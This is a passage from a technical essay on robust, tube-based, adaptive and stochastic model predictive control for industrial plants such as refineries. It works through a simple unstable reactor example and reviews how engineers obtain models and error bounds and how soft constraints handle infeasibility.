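Searching over arbitrary rules is intractable in general, but Scokaert and Mayne showed in 1998 that a tree can replace the rules for linear systems. In the reactor, the disturbance has two extreme values, 0.1 and −0.1. The controller picks one input for now, then one for the case where the first disturbance was 0.1 and another for the case where it was −0.1, and so on for each branch. Two branches that reach the same state must use the same input there, because the controller cannot distinguish them. Since the system is linear and the limits are convex, a policy that works for all sequences of extreme disturbances can be extended by interpolation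 to every sequence in between.

The difficulty is the size of the tree. For the reactor with a ten-step horizon, the tree contains 1,023 inputs instead of ten. Three independent disturbances have eight extreme combinations per step, which raises the number of inputs to about 153 million. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004), in *Feedback min-max model predictive control*, write that solving a min-max problem with constraints and disturbances is generally too demanding for practical use. Most later work tries to keep the benefit of feedback without the tree.

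In 1996 Kothare, Balakrishnan and Morari had already published a much cheaper method, which deals with errors in the model's coefficients. The true matrices $A$ and $B$ may be any mixture of several known extreme cases, and may even change from step to step. The controller looks for a single feedback law $u=Fx$ and a single matrix $P$ such that

$$(A_j+B_jF)^{T}P\,(A_j+B_jF)-P\preceq-(Q+F^{T}RF)$$

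for every extreme case $j$, where $Q$ and $R$ are the weights on states and inputs. If the inequality holds, $x^{T}Px$ falls at every step by at least the cost of that step, whichever plant is the true one, so its present value is an upper bound on the whole future cost. The states with $x^{T}Px$ below some level form an ellipsoid that the plant never leaves, and the controller requires this ellipsoid to lie within the limits. After a change of variables, all these conditions become linear matrix inequalities, a kind of constraint that standard software handles efficiently. The controller solves the problem again at each step and usually finds a more aggressive $F$ as the state approaches the target.

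Suppose the reactor has no disturbance, but its growth factor may be anything from 1.3 to 1.7 instead of exactly 1.5. A law $u=-kx$ shrinks the deviation in every case if $k$ is between 0.7 and 2.3. The input limit requires $k|x|\le1$, so the method works for any starting deviation smaller than about 1.43. At a deviation of 1.4 it has to use a weak gain of about 0.7, while at 0.5 it can use any gain in that range up to 2.

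In its basic form, the method does not handle a persistent disturbance such as $w$, which acts on the reactor even when it is at its target. It also lacks the free sequence of moves that makes predictive control flexible. *Robust Model Predictive Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (Smith, 2004) combines matrix inequalities with planned moves. Feedback holds the state inside an ellipse despite disturbances and model errors, while a planned input moves the ellipse towards the target. The controller plans the path of a region instead of a point, which is the main idea behind a tube.

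### Building a tube

A tube is a sequence of sets, around a nominal plan, that contain the true state for every allowed disturbance. *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005) gave the version that most later papers start from. One can build the tube for the reactor by hand.

The controller plans for an imaginary reactor with no disturbance, whose temperature is $z$ and whose input is $v$:

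$$z(k+1)=1.5\,z(k)+v(k)$$

The real temperature $x$ will drift away from $z$. To pull it back, the controller adds a correction proportional to the error $e=x-z$. With a gain of −1.2, the real input is

$$u=v-1.2\,(x-z)$$

Subtracting one reactor from the other gives the behaviour of the error:

$$e(k+1)=(1.5-1.2)\,e(k)+w(k)=0.3\,e(k)+w(k)$$

The error now shrinks by 70 per cent at each step before the next disturbance adds at most 0.1. If the error is within $0.1/0.7\approx0.143$ of zero, it stays within that range, because $0.3\times0.143+0.1\approx0.143$. The interval $|e|\le0.143$ is the error set, which the table compares with the spread under a fixed plan.

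| Steps ahead | Possible error with fixed inputs | Possible error with gain −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 4.93 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 11.33 | 0.14 |

The controller leaves room for the error by tightening the limits on the nominal plan. The real temperature can be 0.143 above the nominal one, so the nominal temperature must stay within 3.857 instead of 4. The correction can use up to $1.2\times0.143=0.171$ of the heating or cooling, so the nominal input must stay within 0.829 instead of 1. A nominal plan that satisfies these tighter limits keeps the real reactor within the original ones for every disturbance in $W$.

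With at most 0.829 units of cooling, the controller can hold the nominal reactor if $|z|\le2\times0.829=1.657$. Adding the error of 0.143 gives 1.8, so in this example the tube controller can hold the reactor over the same range as the best possible controller.

Suppose that the real temperature is 1.6, the nominal one is 1.5 and the planned input is −0.8. The nominal temperature falls to 1.45. The controller applies −0.92 to the real reactor, and with a disturbance of 0.1 the real temperature becomes 1.58. The error between them grows from 0.1 to 0.13. After another step with the same planned input and disturbance, the nominal temperature is 1.375, the real one is 1.514, and the error is 0.139. Even if every disturbance pushes the same way, the error levels off at about 0.143.

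Engineers tightened constraints by hand long before tube MPC existed. For example, an operator might keep a furnace's setpoint below its temperature limit to leave room for variation. Tube MPC calculates this margin from the disturbance bound and the correcting gain, and also reserves part of the actuator's range.

### The calculation at each step

For a general linear system, let $E$ be the error set, $K$ the correcting gain, and $X$ and $U$ the permitted states and inputs. The tightened sets are

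$$Z=X\ominus E,\qquad V=U\ominus KE$$

where $X\ominus E$ means the points that stay in $X$ whichever member of $E$ one adds to them. At each step the controller measures $x$ and chooses a nominal starting state $z_0$ and inputs $v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}$ such that $x-z_0$ is in $E$, all the nominal states and inputs are in $Z$ and $V$, and $z_N$ is in a terminal set that meets the tightened limits. It applies $v_0+K(x-z_0)$.

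Letting the controller choose $z_0$, instead of fixing it at the measured state, repairs the shifted-plan argument. The error set $E$ was built so that the real state is certain to be within $E$ of the old plan's next nominal state. The controller can therefore continue the old plan from that nominal state, as if no disturbance had happened. If it had to restart the nominal plan from the measured state, the old plan would begin in the wrong place and the proof would fail again.

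The designer computes $E$, $K$ and the tightened limits in advance, so the calculation at each step is still a quadratic program. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, describe it as only marginally more complex than ordinary MPC. They prove that the real state converges exponentially to the set $E$ around the target, but not to the target itself, because new disturbances keep arriving. The reactor's temperature ends up within 0.143 of its target and keeps varying within that range.

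The controller also no longer minimises a worst-case cost, only the cost of the nominal plan. Chisci, Falugi and Zappa make the same division, optimising nominal performance while guaranteeing the constraints robustly. This is sensible for a plant whose operators want profit in normal operation and need only safety when disturbances are severe.

### What a tube costs with more than one state

The reactor example is favorable to tube-based control, because any correcting gain between about −0.56 and −1.5 recovers the full range of 1.8. Only a quite poor choice of gain would reduce it. With a gain of −2, for example, the error overshoots at each step and can reach 0.2, the corrections take 0.4 of the input, and the range shrinks to 1.4.

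When a plant has several state variables, tube-based control usually performs worse than the best policy would. The controller tightens each limit by the largest error in that direction, even though no single sequence of disturbances may produce all those errors together. It also applies the same correcting rule whatever the plant's state, whereas an optimal policy could respond differently near a limit. *Robust Adaptive Lyapunov-Based MPC*, a 2026 paper with an experiment on a quadcopter, lists the usual complaints about worst-case design, including excessive tightening and the possibility that no feasible plan remains.

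Raković and Mayne reduce the share of the state and input limits that the correction uses up. They replace the fixed linear gain with a planned response to each disturbance over the next few steps, which removes the disturbance's effect completely by the last step. The error set then contains only what remains of the most recent disturbances. An optimisation carried out in advance picks the responses that use up the smallest share of the limits.

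Their example has two states, which behave like the position and speed of an object that the controller can push. The position may not exceed 1.85, the speed may not exceed 2, and the input is limited to 2.4 in either direction. The disturbance can add up to 0.5 to each state at each step. The matrices they report imply that the nominal position must stay below 0.925 and the nominal speed below 1, half of the original limits. The corrections reserve about 0.88 of the 2.4 available for the input, or 37 per cent. In the simulation, with a horizon of 21 steps and random disturbances, the state stays inside the tube, as the theorem requires. The disturbances here are large, and a refinery would be unlikely to accept a controller that kept it so far from its most profitable conditions.

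### When the disturbance is larger than the bound

Suppose the reactor is at 1.8 and the true disturbance is 0.2, which exceeds the designer's bound. Even with full cooling, the temperature rises to 1.9 and then to 2.05. At 1.9 the robust optimisation problem already has no solution. At 2.05 full cooling would lead to 2.075 even without a disturbance, so only a disturbance in the other direction could bring the temperature down.

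In two steps, the system can go from a state with a complete mathematical guarantee to one where failure is practically certain. The proof was correct. If the disturbance bound had been 0.2, the controller would have accepted only starting states up to 1.6.

The same disturbance is harmless near the target. With a nominal temperature of zero and a gain of −1.2, disturbances of 0.2 produce errors of at most 0.286 and corrections of at most 0.343, well within the limits. So a wrong bound does not always cause an accident. The danger is greatest near the limits, where operators want to run refineries.

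A designer can choose a larger bound to be safe, but every extra 0.1 removes another 0.2 from the range. No controller can guarantee protection against every conceivable disturbance.

### Chance constraints

If extreme disturbances are rare, it seems wasteful to plan for them at every step. Stochastic MPC assumes a probability distribution for the disturbance and replaces the hard limit with a chance constraint, such as

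$$\Pr\big(|x(k)|\le4\big)\ge0.99$$

The controller then tightens the limit enough to cover 99 per cent of the possible errors, instead of all of them. It can run the plant closer to the limit, and the designer can model the errors with distributions that have no maximum, such as the normal distribution.

A controller that runs once a minute and satisfies this constraint exactly may still break the limit about 14 times a day, or more than 5,000 times a year, because it takes so many steps. If violations were independent, the probability of a day without any would be about one in two million. In practice they cluster, because a reactor that is too hot now will probably still be too hot in a minute. Clustering makes the episodes fewer and longer, but the expected total time over the limit is the same.

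With one-minute control steps, keeping the probability of a violation at each step below about one in 53 million is enough to give a 99 per cent chance of no violation in a whole year. This bound comes from adding up the probabilities, so it does not assume that the steps are independent. But one in 53 million minutes is about once a century, and no plant has a century of records from which to estimate how often its worst disturbances occur, so the estimate would depend on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail. Chance constraints are therefore better suited to a product specification that a plant can occasionally miss than to a limit whose violation destroys the plant.

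Unbounded noise can also require larger corrections than the actuators can make. In the reactor's tube, the correction is 1.2 times the error, so an unbounded error requires an unbounded correction. A cooling valve can open only so far. With normally distributed noise and limited cooling, the unstable reactor will certainly pass its limit eventually, because each step carries some probability of a disturbance too large to handle.

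*A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints* (2026) addresses the actuator problem and tests its method on a simulated chemical reactor. The controller regulates the concentration of one substance in a stirred tank by changing the dilution rate, which is usually 25 and must stay between 0 and 50. The noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.003 per step in each concentration, while the usual concentrations are 2.5 and 1. A hard input limit is far less dangerous here than in the made-up reactor, because this one returns to its steady state by itself. Without control, a deviation in the first concentration shrinks by about 5 per cent per step, so noise makes it vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.01.

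### Tubes that shrink as the controller learns

A designer who knows little about a plant has to choose wide bounds, and the resulting controller stays conservative for as long as it runs. Adaptive tube MPC starts with wide bounds and uses measurements to narrow them while the plant runs.

Suppose the reactor's growth factor $a$ could be anything from 1.3 to 1.7, with disturbances up to 0.1. The controller has to allow for 1.7, so it can hold only $|x|\le1.29$. Now suppose the temperature is 1, the controller applies $u=-0.5$, and the next measurement is 1.05. Then $a=1.55-w$, so $a$ must be between 1.45 and 1.65. This one measurement halves the uncertainty, and the controller can now hold $|x|\le1.38$. Control theorists call this set-membership identification, because the controller keeps the set of all models that the data have not ruled out.

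The true model never leaves this set, provided that the disturbance bound is correct. If the bound is wrong, learning can make things worse by permanently excluding the true model. Suppose that $a$ is 1.5 and the disturbance in that step was 0.2. The measurement would be 1.2, and the controller would narrow $a$ to between 1.6 and 1.7. Its later guarantees would then not apply to the real plant. Later data may contradict the remaining models too and leave the set empty, which would show that some assumption was false.

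*Adaptive Tube MPC* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) applies this to linear systems. Their controller keeps a best estimate of the model and treats the difference between the estimate and the true plant as part of the disturbance. As the set of possible models shrinks, it recalculates the correcting gain, the tube's cross-section and the terminal set. Most earlier methods needed one gain that stabilises every model in the original set, and such a gain may not exist. Their method needs only a suitable gain for each model separately and a compatibility condition between successive estimates.

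Changing the optimisation problem mid-run could easily break recursive feasibility, since a plan that satisfied the old problem may not satisfy the new one. If the updated problem has no solution, the controller therefore falls back to the previous estimate and gain, for which the old plan still works. Dey and Bhasin prove that the controller with this rule is recursively feasible and robustly stable, provided that the initial problem is feasible, the full state is measured, and the initial bounds on both the model and the disturbance are correct.

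They also assume that a terminal set exists for the initial uncertainty. This is a stricter assumption than it sounds, because the effect of a model error grows with the state, so the bound on the combined disturbance depends on how large the limits allow the state to be. In the made-up reactor, with an estimate of 1.5 and a temperature limit of 4, a possible error of 0.2 in the growth factor adds $0.2\times4=0.8$ to the disturbance of 0.1. The total of 0.9 is above two thirds, so no terminal set exists and the theorem does not apply, even though the reactor can be controlled within 1.29. Lowering the temperature limit to 2 would reduce the total to 0.5.

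Their numerical example has two states limited to 20, an input limited to 10, disturbances up to 0.1 and three extreme models. Starting from 18 and −18 with a ten-step horizon, the controller respects every limit. After one step, its tube is already visibly narrower than a standard robust controller's, and it reaches the neighbourhood of the target faster and with a lower objective value. The example is a single small simulated system, chosen to make the tubes easy to draw.

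Sensors in a real plant rarely measure its whole state. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) estimates the state, the model and the initial condition together from the outputs, and enlarges the tube by the possible error in the state estimate. The proof then also needs a known bound on the initial state.

Ghiasi, Kiumarsi and Modares (2025), in *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes*, try to avoid the dependence on the size of the operating region. They use a short batch of data to describe directly how the plant could behave under the correcting feedback, instead of adding up the largest possible model errors over all permitted states and inputs. They also discard disturbances that would contradict the data or known physics. The method can start from a very loose disturbance bound and tighten it, but it still assumes that the true disturbances lie within that first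 bound and the true model lies within a given prior set.

For nonlinear plants, the theory is less complete. Buerger and Cannon (2026), in *Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes*, assume that the plant is a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights. Their controller approximates the plant with a linear model along the current plan and includes the approximation error in an ellipsoidal tube. They prove that the controller's optimization stays feasible even if the computer has time for only one iteration per time step.

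They also report computing times, which few of these papers do. On a laptop, one round averaged 0.05 seconds for a system with two states and two unknown weights, 2.5 seconds for one with eight states, eight unknown weights and two inputs, and 11 seconds for one with twelve states, twelve unknown weights and four inputs. The controller normally needs several rounds per step to converge. Recalculating the shape of the tube for the eight-state system took more than 100 seconds. The test systems were random, with quadratic nonlinearities, and had limits on their inputs but none on their states.

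Eleven seconds would be acceptable for a controller that runs once a minute. But if the numbers of states and unknown weights increase together, the number of constraints grows roughly with their cube, so a plant with 100 of each would need nearly 600 times as many constraints as one with twelve of each. Adaptive tubes are still far from working at the scale of the 1999 olefins controller, which had hundreds of inputs and outputs.

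### A tube on a simulated chemical reactor

*A Robust Model Predictive Control Method for Networked Control Systems* (2025) includes a test on a simulated stirred-tank reactor, a process closer to those that refineries run. Three reactions take place in the tank, and their rates rise steeply with temperature. The controller measures the temperature and the concentration of the reactant, and can add or remove up to 100,000 kilojoules of heat per hour. Because the reactor is nonlinear, the controller calculates a new correcting gain for each point of the predicted path.

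Under a strong disturbance to the concentration, ordinary MPC failed to keep the reactor in the desired terminal set and seemed to be going unstable by the end of the simulation, while the tube controller kept it in that set. The simulation is evidence that a correcting gain helps a nonlinear reactor resist disturbances. However, the tube controller ran without the tightened limits, and the paper acknowledges that it therefore no longer guaranteed the constraints.

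## Where the model and its error bound come from

The disturbance bound that a tube controller relies on has to come from what engineers know about the plant. In a refinery, they learn most of this from a week or two of tests on the running unit.

### Testing the plant

The standard experiment is a step test. An engineer moves one input, such as the setpoint of a fuel valve, by a small amount, holds it there, and records how every output responds until the outputs settle. According to Qin and Badgwell, each input gets 8 to 15 such steps, and engineers watch the plant around the clock for as long as 5 to 15 days. Slow settling accounts for much of that time. Testing ten inputs with ten steps each would take 200 hours if the plant needed two hours to settle after each step.

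During the test, nobody may retune the simple control loops underneath, because the model describes the plant together with those loops. Operators may intervene to avoid a critical situation, but they may not move several inputs in step with each other, because nobody could then work out which input caused which effect.

Software then fits a model to the records. For one input and one output, a common form is

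$$\min_{h_1,\dots,h_n}\;\sum_k\Big(y^m_k-\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i\,u_{k-i}\Big)^2$$

where $h_i$ is the effect of the input on the output $i$ steps later, and $n$ is typically between 30 and 120. This least-squares fit makes the squared errors small in total. A robust guarantee depends on the largest error that could ever occur, which the fit does not try to limit.

Before the controller takes over, engineers compare its predictions with what the plant does. They also simulate the controller with deliberately wrong models, though Qin and Badgwell warn that even thorough simulation usually cannot cover every scenario.

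Newer software can run the test while the predictive controller stays on. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) describes a test on a catalytic reformer at a Saudi Aramco refinery, in which the software moved seven inputs at once and finished in about four days, much sooner than the original test. Such software can also rank each fitted model from 1 to 5 by its prediction errors and the uncertainty in its coefficients. Engineers still choose which stretches of data to use. Many of them prefer a very crude model with only a gain, a delay and a time constant, because a colleague who is not a control specialist can tell whether those numbers are plausible.

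### Beyond the tested range

Qin and Badgwell write that models fitted to data mostly interpolate between the data points, so they generally can't be expected to predict accurately outside the range of the tests. A linear model of a furnace predicts that doubling the change in fuel doubles the change in temperature, however large the change.

The tests also tend to avoid the conditions that matter most. Forbes and colleagues note that the most informative experiments are likely to push the process past its operating limits, so plants look for cleverer experiments or accept some lost production. The predictive controller then runs the unit as close to those limits as it can, where there is often the least data.

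More flexible models can make this worse. The slope of a common type of neural network falls to zero outside its training range, so a controller using the network would calculate that its valves have no effect. One commercial product, Aspen Target, computes a confidence index for the network and gradually switches the network off when the index is low, so that the controller relies on a linear model instead. This is a sensible precaution, although the linear model has no data there either. Models built from mass and energy balances predict over a much wider range, but they take more work to write, and engineers still estimate some of their coefficients from test data.

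### What bias correction hides

Most commercial controllers add a constant bias to their predictions. For a stable process, this removes any lasting offset from the target, but it is the wrong correction for errors that depend on what the controller does.

Suppose one unit of fuel raises a heater's temperature by three degrees, but the model's figure is two degrees. The temperature may rise by at most 50 degrees, and the plant earns most at that limit. The controller adds ten units of fuel and predicts a rise of 20 degrees, but the thermometer shows a rise of 30. The controller treats the extra ten degrees as an outside disturbance. It then calculates that a rise of 50 degrees requires 20 units in total, because $2\times20+10=50$. With 20 units, the temperature actually rises by $3\times20=60$ degrees, which exceeds the limit.

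If the controller waits for the heater to settle before each move, the next corrections take the temperature to 45, 52.5 and 48.75, and it ends up at 50. A controller that penalises abrupt moves would overshoot less. If the true gain were more than twice the model's, the swings in this example would grow. Once the heater has settled, the corrected prediction matches the thermometer exactly, even though the model's gain is still a third too low.

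This matters to anyone deriving a disturbance bound from past prediction errors. If the fuel varied by only one unit during a quiet month, the wrong gain made the error vary by only one degree, but a move of ten units would change the error by ten degrees.

Bias correction can also hide a faulty thermometer. Qin and Badgwell found that most products detect when a sensor fails completely, but generally not when it drifts within its normal range. If a thermometer gradually reads lower, the controller adds heat, so the equipment gets hotter while the display shows the temperature on target.

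For an unstable process, the simple correction fails altogether because it adjusts the predicted output but not the model's internal state. In the made-up reactor, an error of 0.01 in that state would grow to 0.58 in ten steps.

### How models age

Even a good model becomes less accurate as the plant changes. Catalysts lose activity, deposits build up in heat exchangers, the refinery buys a different crude, and maintenance crews replace equipment. Changes to the lower-level control loops can also make the model less accurate, and Qin and Badgwell note that significant retuning may require a new model.

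Suppose fouling reduces the made-up reactor's maximum cooling from 1 unit to 0.8. With disturbances up to 0.1, the range any controller can hold shrinks from 1.8 to 1.4. A controller with the old model still accepts a starting point of 1.7, because its calculation includes cooling the exchanger can no longer deliver.

The published figures on decay are mostly about money. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, predictive controllers and real-time optimisers commonly deliver only half their original value within three years, and within five the company often starts a project much like the first. The article's estimate is that 25 per cent of predictive controllers fail within months of commissioning, and that another 40 per cent, with inadequate support and no monitoring, fail within about three years. It also cites a survey in which advanced controllers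 ran 86 per cent of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants in which they ran 77 per cent of the time.

These numbers come from a trade magazine, and "fail" here need not mean that a limit was broken. A controller that operators have switched off has failed as an investment without endangering anybody. The model is also not always the cause. Control Global reports that the main causes of trouble on a crude oil unit at the refiner Tesoro included model degradation, lack of operator support, changed objectives, and deterioration in analysers and PID loops. Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* lists changes in process dynamics alongside shortages of staff and training. Still, it would be irresponsible to assume that an error bound measured at commissioning holds three years later.

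Plants therefore monitor their controllers, with mixed success. Forbes and colleagues cite a survey in which 33 per cent of Japanese users called dealing with performance deterioration a major problem, and say the industry has no standard way to monitor it. Saudi Aramco runs more than 100 predictive controllers at 20 facilities. Every day or week, support staff typically check how often a controller is on and which variables are stuck at a limit. Specialists review the quality of the models monthly or quarterly. These reviews are probably frequent enough for ordinary control, since most chemical processes do not change quickly. But a robust guarantee would need a bound wide enough to cover any drift that might occur between reviews.

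### Judgement, consistency and confidence

The simplest source of a bound is an engineer's judgement. Among the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed, only Honeywell's RMPCT used such a bound to tune the controller automatically. The user entered an estimate of how wrong the model might be, and the software chose the tuning that performed best in the worst case. By 2015, according to Forbes and colleagues, almost every package calculated the uncertainty of its models, but the controllers made no explicit use of it. They write that robust MPC theory "remains largely unavailable to the practitioner". An engineer with a doubtful model could tune the controller more cautiously or discard the model.

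Relying on judgement means assuming that the engineer has thought of every error that matters. Data can refute the judgement if the engineer writes it down as a number. For example, a step test that gave a gain of 3 would refute a claim that the heater's gain is within 20 per cent of 2. If the engineer expresses the judgement only by tuning the controller cautiously, there is no definite claim to test.

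Set-membership estimation, which the adaptive tube controllers use, replaces part of the judgement with a calculation. For a linear plant with disturbances up to $\bar w$, the models that the data have not ruled out form the set

$$\big\{(A,B):\;\|x_{k+1}-Ax_k-Bu_k\|\le\bar w\ \text{ for every recorded step } k\big\}$$

In *Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets*, Zhang, Gheorghe and colleagues (2026) build a controller directly from such a set. The set is certain to contain the true plant if the plant is linear and unchanging and $\bar w$ is correct. They assume that $\bar w$ is known, so the method derives a bound on the model from a bound on the disturbance, which somebody still has to supply. In *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025), the running controller encloses the remaining models in a box, which is easier to compute with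 than their exact set.

*Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) points out that a fault can leave the set of models empty, because the measurements before and after it come from different systems. But a small fault may leave some models in the set. Suppose that earlier data put the reactor's growth factor between 1.45 and 1.65, and that a richer feed then raises it to 1.7. At a temperature of 1, with an input of −0.7 and no disturbance, the next temperature is 1. This is consistent with any factor from 1.6 to 1.8, so the controller narrows its range to 1.6–1.65. That range excludes the true value, but because it isn't empty, the controller detects no fault. If the factor had jumped to 1.9, a measurement under the same conditions would have left no models, and the controller could have raised an alarm.

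The third source is statistics. The designer assumes something about the disturbance's probability distribution, rather than its maximum size, and calculates a region that contains the true model with, say, 99 per cent confidence. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) does this for a wide class of nonlinear systems, using a finite amount of data. The noise can be arbitrarily large, but its distribution must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values become rare at least as quickly as under a normal distribution.

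Later data can refute a confidence region if too many measurements are inconsistent with it. The assumption about extreme values is much harder to check, because a record contains few of them. Suppose a designer records disturbances once a minute for ten days and uses the largest and smallest as the bounds. If the disturbances are independent and their distribution never changes, the chance that any later one falls outside the bounds is $2/(14{,}400+1)$, or about one in 7,200, which is once every five days on average. A year of records would reduce this to about once every six months, which is still far too often for a limit that the plant must never break.

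### Guarantees with a stated confidence

Several recent controllers learn both the model and its error bound from data, and their guarantees hold only with a certain probability. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) considers linear systems and uses a tube whose cross-section can change size but not shape. It proves that, if the problem is feasible at the start, recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction hold at all later steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. This guarantee is stronger than a chance constraint, which allows a small probability of violation at every step. If a company installed 100 such controllers with $\delta=0.01$, and all the assumptions held, it should expect at most about one to ever become infeasible or violate a constraint.

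In *Data-Driven Koopman MPC Using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes*, Zhong, del Rio-Chanona and Petsagkourakis (2025) control a nonlinear system using a linear model whose variables include squares and cubes of the system's state variables, which improves the fit. They prove that if the problem is feasible at the start and five assumptions hold, it stays feasible at all later times with probability $1-\beta-\delta_h$. Here $\beta$ is the allowed probability that the estimated distribution of disturbances is too far from the true one, and $\delta_h$ is the allowed probability that the estimated error set is too small.

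The controller was tested on a simulated mass on a spring, using 50,000 data points for the model and 330 more for the disturbances. The speed had to stay at or below 0.6 with at least 90 per cent probability, and it did so in the simulations.

The proof seems to need more than the data provide. To bound the model's errors, Zhong and colleagues draw a box around all the errors in the data. Their lemma says that the box will contain at least a fraction $1-\epsilon_h$ of errors, with confidence $1-\delta_h$, if the number of data points is at least

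$$\frac{\ln(2/\delta_h)}{2\epsilon_h^2}$$

With 50,000 points and $\delta_h=0.01$, $\epsilon_h$ is about 0.0073. The lemma therefore allows one error in 137 to fall outside the box, which would be one every 14 seconds for a controller that runs ten times a second. But the theorem treats the box as containing every possible error, and $\epsilon_h$ does not appear in its probability. The lemma also applies to errors like those in the training data, which came from random inputs, whereas the controller's inputs are not random. One of the five assumptions is that the estimated range of disturbances contains the true range, which is what a plant engineer would want to establish.

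They also show that a small sample can lead to a serious underestimate of the safety margin. Using five disturbances and the setting they later used in the controller, they estimated a margin of 0.008, while the correct value was 0.09. Ten disturbances gave 0.088.

*A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proves that its controller will always have a move to send, because the optimisation problem always has a solution at the next step. That solution may need a positive slack variable, in which case the original constraints may be violated. The proof that no slack is needed applies only if the latest prediction error was inside the set that the controller had learned.

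In *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems*, Razani (2026) obtains a very tight error bound, 0.0018, for a simulated chaotic oscillator. The system stayed inside the tube for all 20,000 controlled steps. However, the 1,500 training samples had no noise and included the exact rates of change, which no real sensor provides. Razani could also use the oscillator's true equations to derive the bound, because the oscillator is a standard benchmark. He acknowledges that he could not prove by worst-case calculation that the actuators would stay within their range, so he checked this in the simulation, where they peaked at 70 per cent of the limit.

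### Leaks, stuck valves and side reactions

All these methods choose among models of a form that somebody picked in advance. If the plant does something that no model of that form can represent, more data from normal operation may not help.

A mild case is a benchmark problem on blending fuel gas. It left out the dynamics of the equipment that consumes the gas, which was ordinary equipment working as intended. *Modelling of consumer dynamics to improve fuel gas blending control* (Sibiya, Wiid and colleagues, 2024) adds these dynamics and examines the mismatch that leaving them out causes in a predictive controller's models.

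A side reaction can be much more dangerous. Suppose a second reaction starts to release heat in the made-up reactor once the temperature is three units above target. If all the tests stayed within one unit of the target, the records contain no trace of it. Any model that fits those records could be accurate in that range and badly wrong at 3.5, which is still inside the temperature limit of 4. A leak is similar, because material leaves the vessel by a route the model has no term for. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to cover all the effects that bear on safety. Covering effects like these requires knowledge of chemistry and equipment as well as data.

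A stuck cooling valve shows why widening the disturbance bound would not solve the problem. If the valve sticks at its usual setting and the controller commands full cooling, the difference between commanded and actual cooling is one unit, ten times the assumed disturbance of 0.1. It also exceeds two thirds, the largest disturbance for which any controller could guarantee that the reactor stays within its limits. The error grows with the amount of cooling commanded, so it is not random. In normal operation, a valve that seldom moves may be stuck for weeks without affecting the data, because it has not been commanded to move.

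If the reactor is at 1 when its valve sticks, the temperature rises to 1.5, 2.25, 3.38 and then 5.06, past the limit in four steps. A set-membership estimator would detect the fault after the first step, because no model in its set would fit the data. The controller still could not respond, because the valve would be stuck.

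## Soft constraints and what they give up

Once the made-up reactor has reached 3.38 because of the stuck valve, it would rise to 4.06 even with full cooling. A controller with a hard limit of 4 therefore has no acceptable plan, even if a mechanic frees the valve at that moment. A large disturbance can also leave the controller without an acceptable plan when every valve is working. Wu and Braatz (2024), in *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ1 penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC*, point out that the plant then runs without feedback when it is already in trouble. Engineers commonly avoid this by letting a plan break some of the limits and penalizing the violations.

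### Which limits can bend

A controller can always keep an input within its limits, because it sets the input itself. If a valve can open to at most 100 per cent, the controller never sets it higher. It has much less control over an output, which also depends on what the plant was doing before and on disturbances that have already happened.

*Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC* (Afonso and Galvão) separates physical limits, such as a valve's range, from operating limits, which the plant's operators choose. An operating limit might be the temperature range in which a reactor produces the largest amount of a valuable product, and the operators could accept leaving it for a while. Output limits that are critical for safe operation are more serious, and *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees* (Zeilinger, Morari and Jones, 2014) puts them in the same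 class as physical limits. These safety limits are difficult to handle because nobody wants to break them, but a disturbance can make them impossible to keep.

Suppose the operators of the made-up reactor want the temperature within 1.5 units of its target, well inside the old limit of 4, and an unusually large disturbance pushes it to 1.9 units above the target. Full cooling reduces the gap to 1.85, 1.78, 1.66 and then 1.49, which brings the reactor back in range after four steps. A controller with a hard limit of 1.5 would reject this plan and every other one, because the next temperature breaks the limit whatever the input. A controller with a soft limit would apply full cooling.

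Above 2, softening the constraint lets the controller find a solution at every step, but it doesn't stop the reactor temperature from rising. A soft constraint is useful only if the plant can still recover, so it helps to set the operating limit well inside the range from which recovery is possible.

### The softened problem

The slack variables in the general MPC problem are the amounts by which a plan exceeds its soft limits at each predicted step. That problem penalises only their squares. Perne, Gerkšič and Pregelj, in *Soft Inequality Constraints in Gradient Method and Fast Gradient Method*, also include a linear penalty:

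$$\min_{z,\,s}\;\tfrac12 z^{T}Hz+c^{T}z+w^{T}s+\tfrac12 s^{T}Ws$$

$$C_xz\le b_x+s,\qquad C_uz\le b_u,\qquad s\ge0$$

Here $z$ contains all the planned inputs, and the two terms in $z$ on the first line are the ordinary objective. The rows of $C_x$ express the limits on states or outputs, each loosened by its own slack, while the input limits in $C_u$ stay hard. The vector $w$ weights a penalty proportional to each violation, and the diagonal matrix $W$ weights a penalty on its square. The problem always has a solution, because any permitted inputs satisfy the constraints if the slacks are large enough.

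The controller therefore never rejects a plan for breaking an output limit. If the verifier in a guaranteed safe AI system treated its specification this way, no AI output would fail the check.

Slack variables also make the problem bigger. In Perne and colleagues' test on an aircraft model with two inputs and a ten-step horizon, they add 40 variables to the 20 planned inputs. Perne and colleagues show that a solver can apply the penalties within its iterations without storing the slacks separately. They want to use this method to control plasma in fusion reactors, where the controller has only milliseconds for each calculation.

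### Quadratic and linear penalties

Suppose a controller minimises $(y-10)^2$, and the output $y$ may be at most 8. With a hard limit the answer is 8. With a quadratic penalty of weight $\rho$, the controller instead minimises

$$(y-10)^2+\rho\,\max(0,\,y-8)^2$$

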